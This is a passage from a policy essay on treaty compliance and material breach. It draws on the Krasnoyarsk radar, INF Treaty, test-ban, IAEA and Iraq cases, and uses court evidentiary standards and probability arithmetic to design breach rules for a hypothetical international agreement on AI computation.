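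The supporters had not decided what to do after the announcement. Powell admitted that the government was "kind of short on programmatic responses", meaning military programmes it could start or expand. Carlucci agreed that they should have had a proportionate response ready. *Memorandum From William Heiser, William Tobey, and Robert Linhard* warned Powell that the public would ask what had triggered the declaration, since nothing at the site had changed, and what the government would do about the breach. Officials might end up listing the measures they did not intend to take. Worse, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs might have to tell Congress that the military had not recommended the declaration.

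A few advisers had a further reason to want a declaration of material breach. Graham believed that the treaty was holding back the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's missile defence research programme, and wrote that the United States would eventually have to find a way out of the treaty. Meese suggested deploying missile defences in response to the radar. Webster predicted that Moscow would call the declaration a tactic to escape the treaty and win support for the programme. The violation was real, but it could still serve as a pretext for leaving the treaty, of the kind that the drafters of Article 60 had feared.

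### Pressure without a declaration

Reagan chose to threaten a declaration rather than make one. In *National Security Decision Directive 312* (Foreign Relations of the United States), he told his negotiators to warn the Soviets that the United States would have to consider declaring a material breach if the review did not resolve the problem. He also ordered the Defense Department to prepare possible responses by 1 November. The White House announced the main points on 8 August, in a statement published by the Reagan Library (1988). The Soviets had reason to take the warning seriously, because the Los Angeles Times had already reported in *Accuse Soviets of ABM Breach, Reagan Urged* (1988) that key agencies favoured a declaration by three to two.

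The review opened in Geneva on 24 August. Foreign Relations of the United States' *Editorial Note* records the private talks between Burns and Viktor Karpov, a senior Soviet arms control official. Karpov acknowledged over lunch that the radar was in the wrong location. He proposed limiting it to space tracking by restricting the angle of its beam, and letting the Americans inspect it. He later suggested that the two countries run the station together. The United States refused both proposals because they would leave the structure standing and so would not restore the lost warning time.

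The talks ended without agreement on 31 August. In the United States' *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988), the American delegation said that the violation could not continue indefinitely and that Washington would have to consider declaring a material breach. The delegation also reserved all US rights under international law, as a precaution against any later claim that the United States had acquiesced. It repeated an existing sanction, under which the United States would not conclude two agreements until the radar came down. One was the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which was to cut both countries' long-range nuclear weapons, and the other was an agreement on missile defences and weapons in space.

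Moscow continued to seek concessions in return for dismantling the Krasnoyarsk radar. In September, the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, offered to dismantle it if both sides agreed on a period during which neither would leave the ABM Treaty, according to the *Memorandum of Conversation* in Foreign Relations of the United States. Karpov then asked whether dismantling only the transmitting antenna would be enough, according to the *Memorandum for the Record* in the same series. The Soviets also accused the United States of violating the treaty by modernising its radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England. An internal Soviet paper published by George Washington University discussed trading a halt at Krasnoyarsk for a similar halt in Britain. Washington refused any trade, arguing that Article VI(b) covered only future deployments and that both stations were older than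 the treaty.

Nitze and Timbie, in *Briefing Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President*, worked out what a real correction would require. The site must have no early-warning capability, and building a forbidden radar there must take as long as the negotiators of 1972 had assumed. Both antennas and the buildings that held them therefore had to be removed, though the power supply and some support structures might stay. This definition of a cure is useful because it covers how quickly the violator could start again as well as whether the forbidden activity has stopped.

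The Defense Department's search for stronger responses produced little. *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Carlucci to the President's Assistant* lists eleven options, from keeping older bombers in service to deploying a limited missile defence. The department judged them by thirteen criteria, including cost, reversibility and leverage over Moscow, and no option met them all. It rejected postponing the retirement of two missile submarines because both would run out of fuel during 1989. Carlucci had argued hardest for a declaration in July, but he now called the refusal to conclude new arms treaties "a most fitting political response" and advised building on it.

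The report also weakened one argument for a declaration. Powell had told Reagan in his July briefing that the United States must declare a material breach before it could suspend any treaty provision. The Defense Department now advised that a proportionate response could depart from treaty obligations without such a declaration. If so, the government could have used a countermeasure without declaring a material breach.

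Reagan never declared a material breach. On 18 January 1989, two days before he left office, he wrote in his diary that there was no time to change the finding to a "Material Breach". Foreign Relations of the United States quotes the entry.

The Soviet position changed later that year. In September Mikhail Gorbachev promised President George H. W. Bush to remove the radar without conditions. On 23 October Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the station, "as big as an Egyptian pyramid", had openly violated the treaty. He implied that the military had misled civilian leaders, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989). Katayev's note shows that at least one official had understood the problem almost three years earlier. By late May 1990 workers had begun dismantling the station, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Big Radar Station Being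 Dismantled* (1990). The two countries signed START in July 1991.

### The 9M729 missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Its early compliance problems were manageable. In a December 1988 report to Congress, excerpted on the Reagan Library's website, President Reagan said that the Soviets had corrected or were correcting their violations.

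The dispute over the 9M729 missile lasted much longer. The State Department's *Russia's Violation of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018) says that the United States had raised the missile with Russia in more than thirty meetings and other contacts since 2013. In July 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty. Experts from the two countries met five times between 2014 and 2018, twice in sessions of the treaty's Special Verification Commission.

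According to the State Department, Russia denied for more than four years that the missile existed, even though the United States had given it the coordinates of the tests and the names of companies involved in developing and producing the missile. Russia acknowledged the missile only after the United States made its Russian designation public, and then insisted that the range was below 500 kilometres. The State Department complained that Russia refused to supply the testing history or any other evidence for this claim.

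In October 2018 the Trump administration indicated that it planned to leave the treaty. According to *United States Initiates Withdrawal from Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2019), the news reportedly dismayed European allies. On 4 December Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced at NATO headquarters that Russia was in material breach. He said the United States would suspend its obligations in sixty days unless Russia returned to full and verifiable compliance. Russia did not comply, and on 2 February 2019 the United States suspended the treaty and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. It said that Russia could still save the treaty by eliminating all its 9M729 missiles, their launchers and associated equipment.

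The United States based the suspension on customary law and Russia's material breach. It gave sixty days' notice, less than the Vienna Convention's usual three months, but that rule did not bind the United States as treaty law. It based the withdrawal instead on Article XV of the treaty, which allowed a party to leave if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. The United States could therefore leave without persuading anyone else that Russia had broken the treaty.

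The United States had another reason to use the exit clause. After the Soviet Union broke up, other successor states also became parties, so the treaty was arguably no longer bilateral. If so, ending it for breach would have required the agreement of every party except Russia. By withdrawing instead, the United States avoided having to seek that agreement.

Russia blamed the United States for destroying the treaty. It said Washington wanted to build more missiles and had therefore ignored or blocked Russia's practical proposals and its offers of unusual openness. It also said it had questioned American compliance for years. Its best-known complaint was that the launchers at a US missile-defence base in Romania could also fire cruise missiles, which the United States denied. President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation on 2 February as well, calling for a "symmetrical" response.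 The US withdrawal took effect on 2 August 2019, and by then Russia had not destroyed the missiles.

### Why did the outcomes differ?

In 1988 both sides could see the thirty-storey radar and measure its distance from the border, so Moscow could dispute its purpose but not its existence. A missile's range is much harder for outsiders to judge. The United States gave Russia detailed information about the missile tests, but people without access to the intelligence largely had to trust Washington's assessment. NATO's members did trust it, and their support was politically valuable, but that support gave Russia no evidence it felt obliged to accept. The Special Verification Commission could not settle the matter to both sides' satisfaction.

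The military stakes were also different. The Joint Chiefs did not consider the unfinished radar militarily significant, whereas the 9M729, by Trump's account, was already in the field and threatened US allies and troops. A government can wait for years while an idle building site deteriorates, but waiting looks much less attractive when the other side has working missiles. Russia would have had to destroy a weapon it had worked hard to develop, while the Soviets had already stopped building their radar.

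The responses available to the United States matter even more. In 1988 it could withhold START, an agreement Moscow wanted, and Shevardnadze later named the prospect of START as a reason for dismantling the radar. The threat was easy to carry out and to reverse, and it left the ABM Treaty in force. By 2019 the United States had no comparable agreement to offer, and even the future of New START, the remaining treaty on long-range weapons, was in doubt. It mainly responded by developing its own missiles, which put pressure on Russia but also required the United States to stop observing the INF Treaty, which it said it wanted to save.

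It is open to question whether the Trump administration wanted to save the INF Treaty. In 1988 most of Reagan's advisers wanted the radar removed and the ABM Treaty kept. In 2018 the Trump administration first announced that it intended to leave the INF Treaty, and then set Russia a deadline for compliance. American officials were also unhappy that the treaty did not restrict China, a concern that Russia had raised more than a decade earlier. If Moscow expected the Americans to leave anyway, it had little to gain by destroying its missiles. Washington could reply that it had tried diplomacy for five years, under two presidents, without success. Angela Merkel, the German chancellor, accepted that the treaty's collapse was unavoidable after years of Russian violations, but she also pointed out that it had been designed essentially for Europe, and that the United States and Russia had cancelled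 it and left the Europeans "sitting there".

These two cases cannot establish that patience works and declarations fail. They do show that a violator can return to compliance without a declaration, and that a declaration with a deadline does not always restore compliance. But governments are more likely to declare a breach when gentler methods have already failed, so declarations will tend to precede bad outcomes even if they do no harm. The Soviet Union was also under pressure. The United States had publicly threatened a declaration and was withholding START, so nobody can say how much the threat contributed to the Soviet return to compliance.

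The Soviet government was also changing. Shevardnadze condemned the invasion of Afghanistan in the same speech in which he admitted the violation. The Christian Science Monitor's *And in Moscow* suggested he meant to deprive Washington of an argument for its missile-defence programme. Gorbachev might have removed the unfinished and embarrassing radar whatever the Americans called it.

Apart from its effect on Russia, the 2018 declaration gave the United States a legal basis to stop observing the INF Treaty in February 2019. Under the exit clause alone, the United States would have been bound until August.

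## How can the line between minor and material be written into an agreement?

Neither the ABM Treaty nor the INF Treaty defined a material breach, so the parties argued about seriousness only after a violation had occurred, when each side already knew which answer it wanted. Negotiators can settle part of that argument in advance, because paragraph 4 of Article 60 allows a treaty to have its own rules on breach. Past agreements offer four models: a number with an allowance for error, a quantity tied to a danger, a list of conduct, and a general standard. Only the list, in a United Nations resolution on Iraq, used the words "material breach", so a drafter would have to adapt the others.

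### A number with an allowance for error

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1974, prohibited underground nuclear weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The figure came from bargaining. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons and that President Richard Nixon proposed 100 when he arrived in Moscow. The Americans raised their proposal overnight because the defense secretary insisted on at least 150. Van der Vink and Paine think this limit prevailed mostly because it interfered so little with the American weapons programme.

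Weapons designers cannot predict exactly how powerful a test will be, so a government that tested close to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty's limit might exceed it by accident. The Soviets raised the idea of an understanding about such mistakes in the spring of 1974. According to *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, a history published by the Federation of American Scientists, the two governments eventually agreed that one or two "slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as violations. Such breaches would still be a cause for concern, and either side could ask for consultations about them. The United States added that it would review each one to make sure it was not part of a general attempt to exceed the limit.

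The understanding did not define "slight" or "unintended". Fred Iklé, the director of the US arms control agency, learned of an early oral version only in 1976. In *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Iklé)*, he called it "too loose" and asked for much tighter criteria. The White House did not supply them, and in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)*, Brent Scowcroft told the American negotiator not to commit the United States to any particular size of permissible breach. The vagueness had one advantage, because if the governments had agreed that 165 kilotons was a slight breach, designers would probably have started to treat 165 as the limit.

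Designers were already working close to 150 kilotons. Scowcroft confirmed that the United States would test devices designed to yield up to that amount. If actual yields fall evenly above and below the design yield, about half of the tests designed for exactly 150 kilotons will exceed it. Scowcroft asked for measures to make this less likely but did not order designers to leave a margin.

The allowance covered errors in predicting one's own yields. A much longer dispute arose over errors in measuring the other side's. American analysts estimated the size of a Soviet explosion from its seismic waves, using a formula that van der Vink and Paine give in this form:

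*M* = *A* + *B* log *q* + bias correction

Here *M* is the seismic magnitude, *q* is the yield in kilotons, and *A* and *B* are constants estimated from earlier tests of known yield. Because magnitude rises with the logarithm of the yield, a small error in the magnitude multiplies or divides the estimated yield by some factor. US officials described their estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that for a test of exactly 150 kilotons, 95 per cent of estimates would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons.

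The bias correction allows for geology. Hot rock beneath the Nevada test site absorbs much of a seismic wave, while the older, colder rock beneath the Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits it well, so the same explosion looks bigger in Kazakhstan. The Americans had known about the problem since the 1960s. When they applied the Nevada formula to an 80-kiloton test in Alaska, it gave 300 kilotons. In 1977 an Air Force scientific panel accepted that Soviet tests needed a correction but recommended only about half of what the data suggested, because it did not want to underestimate any Soviet explosion. That caution may be sensible when estimating an enemy's strength, but when officials used the same figure to judge compliance, lawful tests near the limit looked like violations.

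In a report to Congress (Reagan Library, 1984), the Reagan administration called the evidence "ambiguous" and admitted that it could not reach a definitive conclusion, but still found a "likely violation". In *Presidential Report to the Congress*, David Hafemeister, a physicist who was the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing at the time, recalls that by 1987 three agencies thought the Soviets had probably broken the limit and three did not, and that Reagan broke the tie in favour of the accusation. The same year, Evernden and Marsh, in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (1987), blamed the neglected geology for what they called incorrect claims of cheating.

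The next administration softened the charge in 1990 but did not quite remove it. Van der Vink and Paine show that the new report still stated that "past evidence suggested" that some Soviet tests had exceeded the limit, although Hafemeister says that the administration removed the accusation. Edward Ifft, one of the treaty's American negotiators, wrote in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that he still did not know whether the Soviets had ever exceeded 150 kilotons, by accident or on purpose, and was not sure how often the Americans had.

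Officials also misunderstood what the uncertainty meant. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might have been 300. But a 300-kiloton test had only about one chance in forty of producing an estimate of 150 or less, as van der Vink and Paine point out. On the same assumptions, a 200-kiloton test would have about one chance in five of appearing lawful, and three such tests would have less than one chance in a hundred of all appearing lawful. This holds only for random errors, because a mistaken geological correction shifts every estimate in the same direction. About half the tests of an honest government that always tested at exactly 150 would appear to be violations. A series of tests is therefore a better basis for judging compliance than a single reading. Van der Vink and Paine report that with the best available correction, all the Soviet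 results fell within the scatter expected from a country that kept to the limit.

The Americans ran into this problem themselves in August 1988, when they invited Soviet scientists to Nevada to see their preferred method of measurement, which calculates the yield from the speed at which the shock wave crushes a cable buried near the bomb. The method put the American explosion at between 155 and 163 kilotons, but US officials insisted that the true yield was below 150. The Soviet news agency TASS agreed, reporting that distant seismic instruments, which the Americans considered unreliable, had measured 140 kilotons.

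The two governments finally brought the treaty into force in December 1990, with new verification rules. According to FAS, these provided for cable measurements at any test planned to exceed 50 kilotons and on-site inspection at any planned to exceed 35. Close scrutiny therefore began far below the legal limit, so that inspectors could collect good data without waiting for a suspected violation. Anyone drafting a numerical limit, including a compute limit, needs to settle the method of measurement and its margin of error as well as the number.

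### A quantity tied to a danger

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities to check that nobody diverts material to weapons, based its main figures on how much material could make a bomb. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, quotes the agency's 2022 glossary, which defines this unit as the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". A significant quantity is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction.

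The uranium figure counts only uranium-235. At 20 per cent uranium-235, the threshold for highly enriched uranium, a significant quantity therefore weighs 125 kilograms in total. For uranium below 20 per cent, the agency uses 75 kilograms of uranium-235, because a weapon-maker would first have to enrich the material further. The figures also allow for losses during manufacture. The Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

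The agency combines quantity with time. Its "detection time" is the longest period that should pass between a diversion and its discovery, and should roughly match the time needed to turn the material into weapon components. According to the glossary passage quoted in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, inspectors should assume the state has already built the secret facilities it needs, tested its processes, and made the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. The usual goals are one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium in fresh form, three months for the same material in spent fuel, and one year for less enriched uranium. But the agency estimates that a prepared state could turn plutonium metal into components in seven to ten days, so an inspection that met the one-month goal could still come too late.

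This approach helps a government explain why the line is where it is. The Americans could not have explained why a 160-kiloton test was dangerous and a 149-kiloton test was not. The IAEA can give a reason for its 8-kilogram figure, and it can revise the figure if weapon designers learn to build a weapon with less.

But a significant quantity is a unit for planning inspections and does not give states permission to divert smaller amounts. A state that secretly removes one kilogram of plutonium has already broken its safeguards agreement. If negotiators made 8 kilograms the threshold for a breach, a state could divert seven without crossing it, or take one kilogram from each of eight plants. Negotiators would have to apply the threshold to the total diverted across sites and over several years, and take account of the state's other capabilities. The agency may accept a longer detection time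 where it has concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities, since seven kilograms are less alarming in a country with no facilities to process them.

### A list of conduct

A line defined by quantities is of little use if inspectors cannot find out what a state has. The UN Security Council faced this problem in Iraq and responded by listing conduct that would count as a breach.

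In April 1991, after a US-led coalition had driven Iraq out of Kuwait, the Council set the terms of a ceasefire in Resolution 687. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and forgo nuclear weapons. Iraq accepted these terms, but the Council had imposed them, so they were not a treaty negotiated between equals.

Iraq obstructed inspections and gave false accounts for years. In Resolution 1441 of November 2002, the UN Security Council found it already in material breach and offered it a final opportunity to comply. Paragraph 4 defined a *further* material breach as "false statements or omissions" in a required new declaration, together with a failure to comply and cooperate fully. The two parts are joined by "and", so on the natural reading, an incomplete declaration from a government that was otherwise cooperating would not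 have been enough.

The paragraph avoided the main weakness of a numerical limit, because inspectors did not have to find a weapon before the Council could act. Inspectors can establish that a door was locked or a witness was missing much more easily than they can establish what a hidden warehouse contains. The paragraph also made the cover-up itself a matter for the Council, so Iraq could not gain by destroying the evidence.

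The first half of the test was harder to apply. In December 2002 Iraq submitted a declaration of about 12,000 pages, in which it denied having any prohibited weapons. Secretary of State Colin Powell said that the omissions amounted to another material breach. But nobody can identify an omission without some belief about what a full account would contain. The United States believed that Iraq still had prohibited weapons, so a declaration that listed none looked false.

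Governments also disagreed about who could act on a further breach. The resolution required violations to be reported to the Council "for assessment", and the Council would then meet to consider the situation. When France, Russia and China voted for the resolution, they said it gave no automatic authority to use force. The United States said that if the Council failed to act decisively, the resolution would not prevent a member state from acting to defend itself. The British attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, advised his government in March 2003 that the United States believed each state could assess the breach for itself, but that he knew of no other government that agreed. Britain instead argued that Iraq's breaches had revived an authorisation of force from 1990. The invasion began that month without a further decision by the Council.

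The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion, reported in 2004 that it had found no stockpiles of prohibited weapons and that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. Iraq had still breached its duties to cooperate and to account for what it had destroyed, but the finding shows that obstruction is weak evidence of hidden weapons. A government may keep inspectors out because it has weapons, because it wants its neighbours to think so, or because it resents the inspection.

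Even if an agreement treats serious obstruction as a material breach, the response should fit the violation that has been proved, not the worst explanation for it. A list of material breaches can also be too rigid. According to Hafemeister, in March 1990 the Soviets refused for ten days to let Americans X-ray missiles leaving the Votkinsk factory, although the INF Treaty allowed the X-rays. The Soviets objected to the procedure, and the X-rays resumed after the Americans changed it. If the treaty had classed every refused inspection as a material breach, the United States would have had grounds to end it over a dispute that the two sides resolved in less than two weeks.

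### A general standard

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which bans the production, possession and use of chemical weapons, sets detailed limits but does not treat every excess as equally serious. For example, a state may hold up to one tonne in total of the most dangerous chemicals for research, medical or protective purposes. A state that exceeds this limit by a few kilograms violates the Convention, but the Convention's members may recommend collective measures against a violator only where "serious damage to the object and purpose" of the Convention may result from prohibited activities.

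Unlike Article 60, this standard focuses on the harm that the violation could do. The word "may" means that members need not wait until the damage has happened. The standard gives no measure of "serious", and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran similarly gave no measure of "significant non-performance".

Paul Nitze, one of Reagan's advisers on the Krasnoyarsk radar, offered a more practical test during the Senate's hearings on the INF Treaty. In the version Hafemeister quotes, verification is effective if the United States can detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. Nitze was describing how good monitoring has to be, but his test can be adapted to define a material breach. A violation would be material if, by the time the other parties discovered it, they could no longer prevent the advantage it gave the violator.

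The Nixon and Ford administrations reasoned in much this way about nuclear tests. They accepted seismic estimates with a factor-of-two error because they thought they would notice a sustained programme of oversized tests, and a single undetected one would not bring much military advantage. By the 1980s Defense Department witnesses disagreed. They argued that Soviet warheads had become smaller, so an illegal test of 300 to 450 kilotons could now be directly useful. A standard based on military significance can adapt to new weapons without a change to the treaty, but it also lets a government revise its view of a breach when its policy changes.

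Another weakness of Nitze's test is that a state could commit a series of small violations, none of them significant alone, and learn each time how much the others would tolerate. James Baker, the secretary of state, addressed this when the Senate considered the START treaty in 1992. He repeated the test and added that verification should also reveal patterns of marginal violations that posed no immediate risk. Even with this addition, the test may miss violations that matter for other reasons. Hafemeister considers the Krasnoyarsk radar a clear violation without military significance, but it still reduced the United States' warning time.

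### Precise lines and general standards compared

Precise limits let officials plan, because an engineer can design a test to stay under 150 kilotons but not to avoid "serious damage". They also encourage officials to go right up to the limit, as the United States did when designing its tests. The start date of the nuclear testing limit had the same effect, since the limit did not apply until 1976 and both countries used the interval to test larger weapons. A former director of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, quoted by van der Vink and Paine, testified that the United States had gathered enough data just before the deadline to certify the warheads for its next generation of missiles. None of this violated the treaty, but it removed much of the treaty's military value.

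A precise line with no tolerance creates a different problem, because the parties may come to excuse some breaches informally. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited underground explosions that spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. Both superpowers' tests sometimes leaked, and the National Security Archive (2013) describes a "gentlemen's agreement" that spared them public criticism for possible breaches. This in effect gave the treaty an unwritten tolerance, but such a tolerance has no agreed limits, and either side can abandon it when relations deteriorate.

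General standards make it harder for a government to follow a treaty's wording while defeating its purpose. But governments argue about what these standards mean, usually when trust is already low. The unratified SALT II agreement of 1979, on long-range nuclear weapons, contained both specific rules and general standards. It prohibited each side from encrypting the radio signals from its missile tests if this "impeded" verification. The United States said that Soviet encryption plainly did so, but the agreement did not specify how much information each side was entitled to receive.

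The agreement also allowed each side only one new type of light intercontinental missile, and defined a new type partly as one that differed from an existing missile by more than 5 per cent in length, diameter or certain weights. Even so, the Soviets maintained that their SS-25 was not a new type, while the Reagan administration called it a "probable violation" but conceded that the evidence was somewhat ambiguous. Numerical limits narrow a dispute to questions of measurement, but the parties still need reliable data to settle them. The precision of a rule therefore does not by itself determine whether it will lead to disputes.

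### The factors a drafter can combine

An agreement can use more than one of these methods. Seven factors recur in the cases, and negotiators have to make a choice about each.

| Factor | What the agreement should settle | A case that shows why |
|---|---|---|
| Size | How large an excess is minor, and whether repeated excesses add up | The nuclear testing understanding left "slight" undefined |
| Intent | What evidence shows that a violation was deliberate | The United States planned to look for a pattern in Soviet tests |
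| Concealment | Whether hiding a small violation makes it material | Iraq's false accounts made its later denials hard to believe |
| Duration | When a continuing violation becomes more serious | The Soviets worked on the Krasnoyarsk radar for more than five years |
| Obstruction | Which refusals are serious, and how quickly a state can correct them | The X-ray dispute at Votkinsk ended after ten days |
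| Reversibility | Whether correction restores what the other parties lost | Dismantling a radar does not return the warning time already used |
| Effect on others' security | Whose security counts, and whether a risk of harm is enough | The Chemical Weapons Convention covers damage that "may result" |

The factors can point in different directions. In 1990 the United States discovered that, before the INF Treaty took effect, the Soviet Union had transferred 72 SS-23 missiles, a type the treaty banned, to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria. They equalled about 4 per cent of the 1,846 missiles that the Soviets destroyed under the treaty, so on size alone this was a minor matter. But the Soviet Union had not disclosed the missiles, and the United States accused it of negotiating in bad faith. According to Hafemeister, the Americans had not asked about such arrangements, partly because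 they did not want to discuss the Pershing missiles that West Germany owned. Concealment is easier to prove if the treaty imposes a clear duty to disclose.

Intent is the hardest factor to prove, but a drafter can sometimes avoid relying on it. The same two governments had to distinguish weapons tests from "peaceful" nuclear explosions, which the Soviets used for work such as excavation and putting out oil-well fires. The devices were too similar to tell apart, so, as Ifft explains, the negotiators used location instead. Any explosion at a declared weapons site counted as a weapons test, and any explosion elsewhere counted as peaceful and came under separate rules, which set the same 150-kiloton limit for each blast.

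An unranked list of factors still works as a general standard, because each government can emphasise the factors that suit it. One solution is to write precise rules for the clearest cases and leave the rest to judgment. On the lake, the thirty-day cure period for up to ten extra boats could apply only if the state reports them. More than thirty extra boats would be a material breach whatever the explanation, and so would barring the other side's inspectors from a harbour for more than a week. For everything in between, the parties would consider whether the state had hidden the boats, how long they had fished, and whether the fish stock could recover.

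Some governments would still send out 110 boats and report them on the last permitted day. The treaty could discourage this by allowing only one such excess in any two years and treating a second as material. It would also need a rule for counting boats that are in harbour for repairs.

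## How sure must a state be before it responds?

A rule that makes thirty extra boats a material breach is useful only if the other state can show that the boats were on the water. Under Article 60, a government that suspects a violation must decide for itself how much doubt to accept. Its response may come too late to matter if it waits for certainty, but acting on suspicion may wreck a working agreement over a violation that never happened.

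### What international courts require

In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than forty sailors died. Britain sued Albania but had no direct proof that the Albanian government knew about the mines. In its 1949 judgment, the International Court of Justice held that Albania's control of its waters did not by itself prove that it knew, or require Albania to prove its innocence. But a state that controls a territory also controls most of the evidence of what happens there. The court therefore allowed Britain "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence", provided that the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt.

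Albania had kept a close watch on the channel, and naval experts the court sent to the coast found that lookouts there would have noticed anyone laying mines. The court concluded that Albania must have known about the mines, and held it responsible for failing to warn the ships. Britain had also suggested that Yugoslav ships laid the mines. The court did not accept this, because such a serious charge against a state required more certainty than the evidence provided.

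The Corfu Channel reasoning suits the reference agreement because a suspected training run would take place in buildings that the accused government controls. The other government could build a case from chip purchases, electricity use and gaps in the records, but it would still have to rule out lawful explanations.

In 2007 the court set a stricter standard in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia. It held that charges of exceptional gravity need "evidence that is fully conclusive", and that the same standard applies to proof that the state was responsible for the acts. For the lesser charge that Serbia had failed to prevent and punish genocide, the court required a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation. It found that Serbia had not committed the genocide at Srebrenica but had failed to prevent it.

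The court has never translated these phrases into percentages. An undeclared training run is much less grave than genocide, so a tribunal would probably accept less than fully conclusive evidence, but nobody can say how much less. Strong suspicion might not be enough. In 1988 the United States attacked Iranian oil platforms after a mine damaged one of its frigates in the Persian Gulf. Other mines in the area carried serial numbers that matched Iranian ones. In 2003 the court called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", and it did not accept the attack as self-defence. That case concerned the use of force, but a government that suspends a treaty also acts first and faces any judgment afterwards.

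### Evidence that a government cannot show

A government may have much stronger evidence of a breach than it can publish. If it publishes a satellite image, it reveals how sharp its cameras are. If it quotes an intercepted call, the other side will change its codes. If it releases an informant's report, the informant may be imprisoned or killed. Sometimes the information came from an ally that has not agreed to its release. The violator also learns from published evidence which traces to hide next time.

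In the Corfu Channel case, Britain refused the court's request for the navy's orders about the ships' passage, citing naval secrecy. The court did not hold the refusal against it. Britain had also swept the channel for mines without Albania's consent, partly to secure evidence, and the court ruled that this violated Albanian sovereignty. An injured state may therefore itself break the law by going to collect the proof it needs.

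Other governments have to decide how much weight to give an unsupported accusation. That depends on how often the accuser would make the same accusation if it were false, either by mistake or to get out of the treaty. The US government's mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction gave other governments a reason to ask it for supporting evidence.

### How much an alarm should change a government's mind

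Suppose the secretariat in the reference agreement examines 2,000 large computations, and one in twenty is a violation. That makes 100 violations and 1,900 lawful computations. A sensor detects 80 per cent of the violations but also gives a false alarm for 5 per cent of the lawful computations. It therefore raises 80 correct alarms and 95 false ones. The probability that any one alarm indicates a violation is

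80 / (80 + 95) ≈ 46%

The figure is much lower than many people would expect from a sensor with a false-alarm rate of only 5 per cent, because lawful computations outnumber violations by nineteen to one. Even a small error rate among the lawful computations can therefore produce more alarms than the violations do.

Now suppose that a second sensor, just as accurate, checks the 175 computations that set off the first, and that its errors have nothing to do with the first sensor's. It confirms 80 per cent of the 80 violations, which is 64, and 5 per cent of the 95 lawful computations, which is about five. The probability after two alarms is

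64 / (64 + 4.75) ≈ 93%

If the second sensor instead raises no alarm, the probability falls to about 15 per cent. A government that then reports the first alarm without mentioning the second sensor's result misleads its audience.

The jump to 93 per cent depends on the sensors being independent. Suppose both estimate computation from electricity use, and a large lawful scientific simulation can cause a false alarm in either. If half of the first sensor's false alarms also set off the second, there are 47.5 false double alarms instead of 4.75, and the probability is 57 per cent. If the second sensor always repeats the first one's result, the probability stays at 46 per cent. The same problem arises when two intelligence agencies rely on the same informant, and it arose when American analysts applied the same mistaken geological correction to a series of Soviet nuclear tests.

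A government's confidence after an alarm also depends on how likely it thought a violation was beforehand. A government that thinks one computation in fifty is a violation will be only 84 per cent sure of one after two independent alarms, while a government that thinks its rival cheats half the time will be 94 per cent sure after a single alarm. The two could accept the same readings and arithmetic and still disagree about what to do. Better sensors and an agreed record of how often past alarms were false both reduce this gap.

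### When a response is worth the risk

The probability a government needs depends on what it plans to do. Let *p* be the probability of a violation, *B* the benefit of acting against a real violation, and *C* the cost of acting against an innocent party, both compared with doing nothing. The expected benefit of a response is *pB* and its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*. The government should respond when

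*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*

which rearranges to

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

The table applies this cutoff to three responses. The values of *B* and *C* are invented, and only their ratio affects the result.

| Response | *B* | *C* | Cutoff | Sufficient evidence in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the records of a computation | 9 | 1 | 10% | One alarm (46%) |
| Suspend a shared benefit until the matter is settled | 10 | 10 | 50% | Two partly correlated alarms (57%) |
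| End the agreement | 10 | 90 | 90% | Two independent alarms (93%) |

The main argument for letting light remedies rest on weaker evidence is that a treaty requiring near-certainty before anyone could ask for records would rule out the easiest way of becoming more certain. But if the treaty let a government leave after one alarm, more than half of those departures would be responses to lawful conduct.

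The rule is less objective than it looks, because the two governments will value *B* and *C* differently. A government that already dislikes the treaty will see little harm in ending it by mistake. The harm from a light remedy also adds up. In the example, 95 of the 175 requests for records would concern lawful work, and if each request exposed commercial or military secrets, *C* would be well above 1. A state that takes countermeasures also runs a legal risk, since it is responsible if its accusation proves wrong.

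The inequality also leaves out the option of waiting. A government loses little by delaying a heavy response until tomorrow if a second reading will arrive then, but it may lose most of *B* if the training run will finish in the meantime. A reversible step, such as pausing the computation for a few days while inspectors look at it, can be sensible at a probability of breach too low to justify a permanent one.

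### Yellow rain

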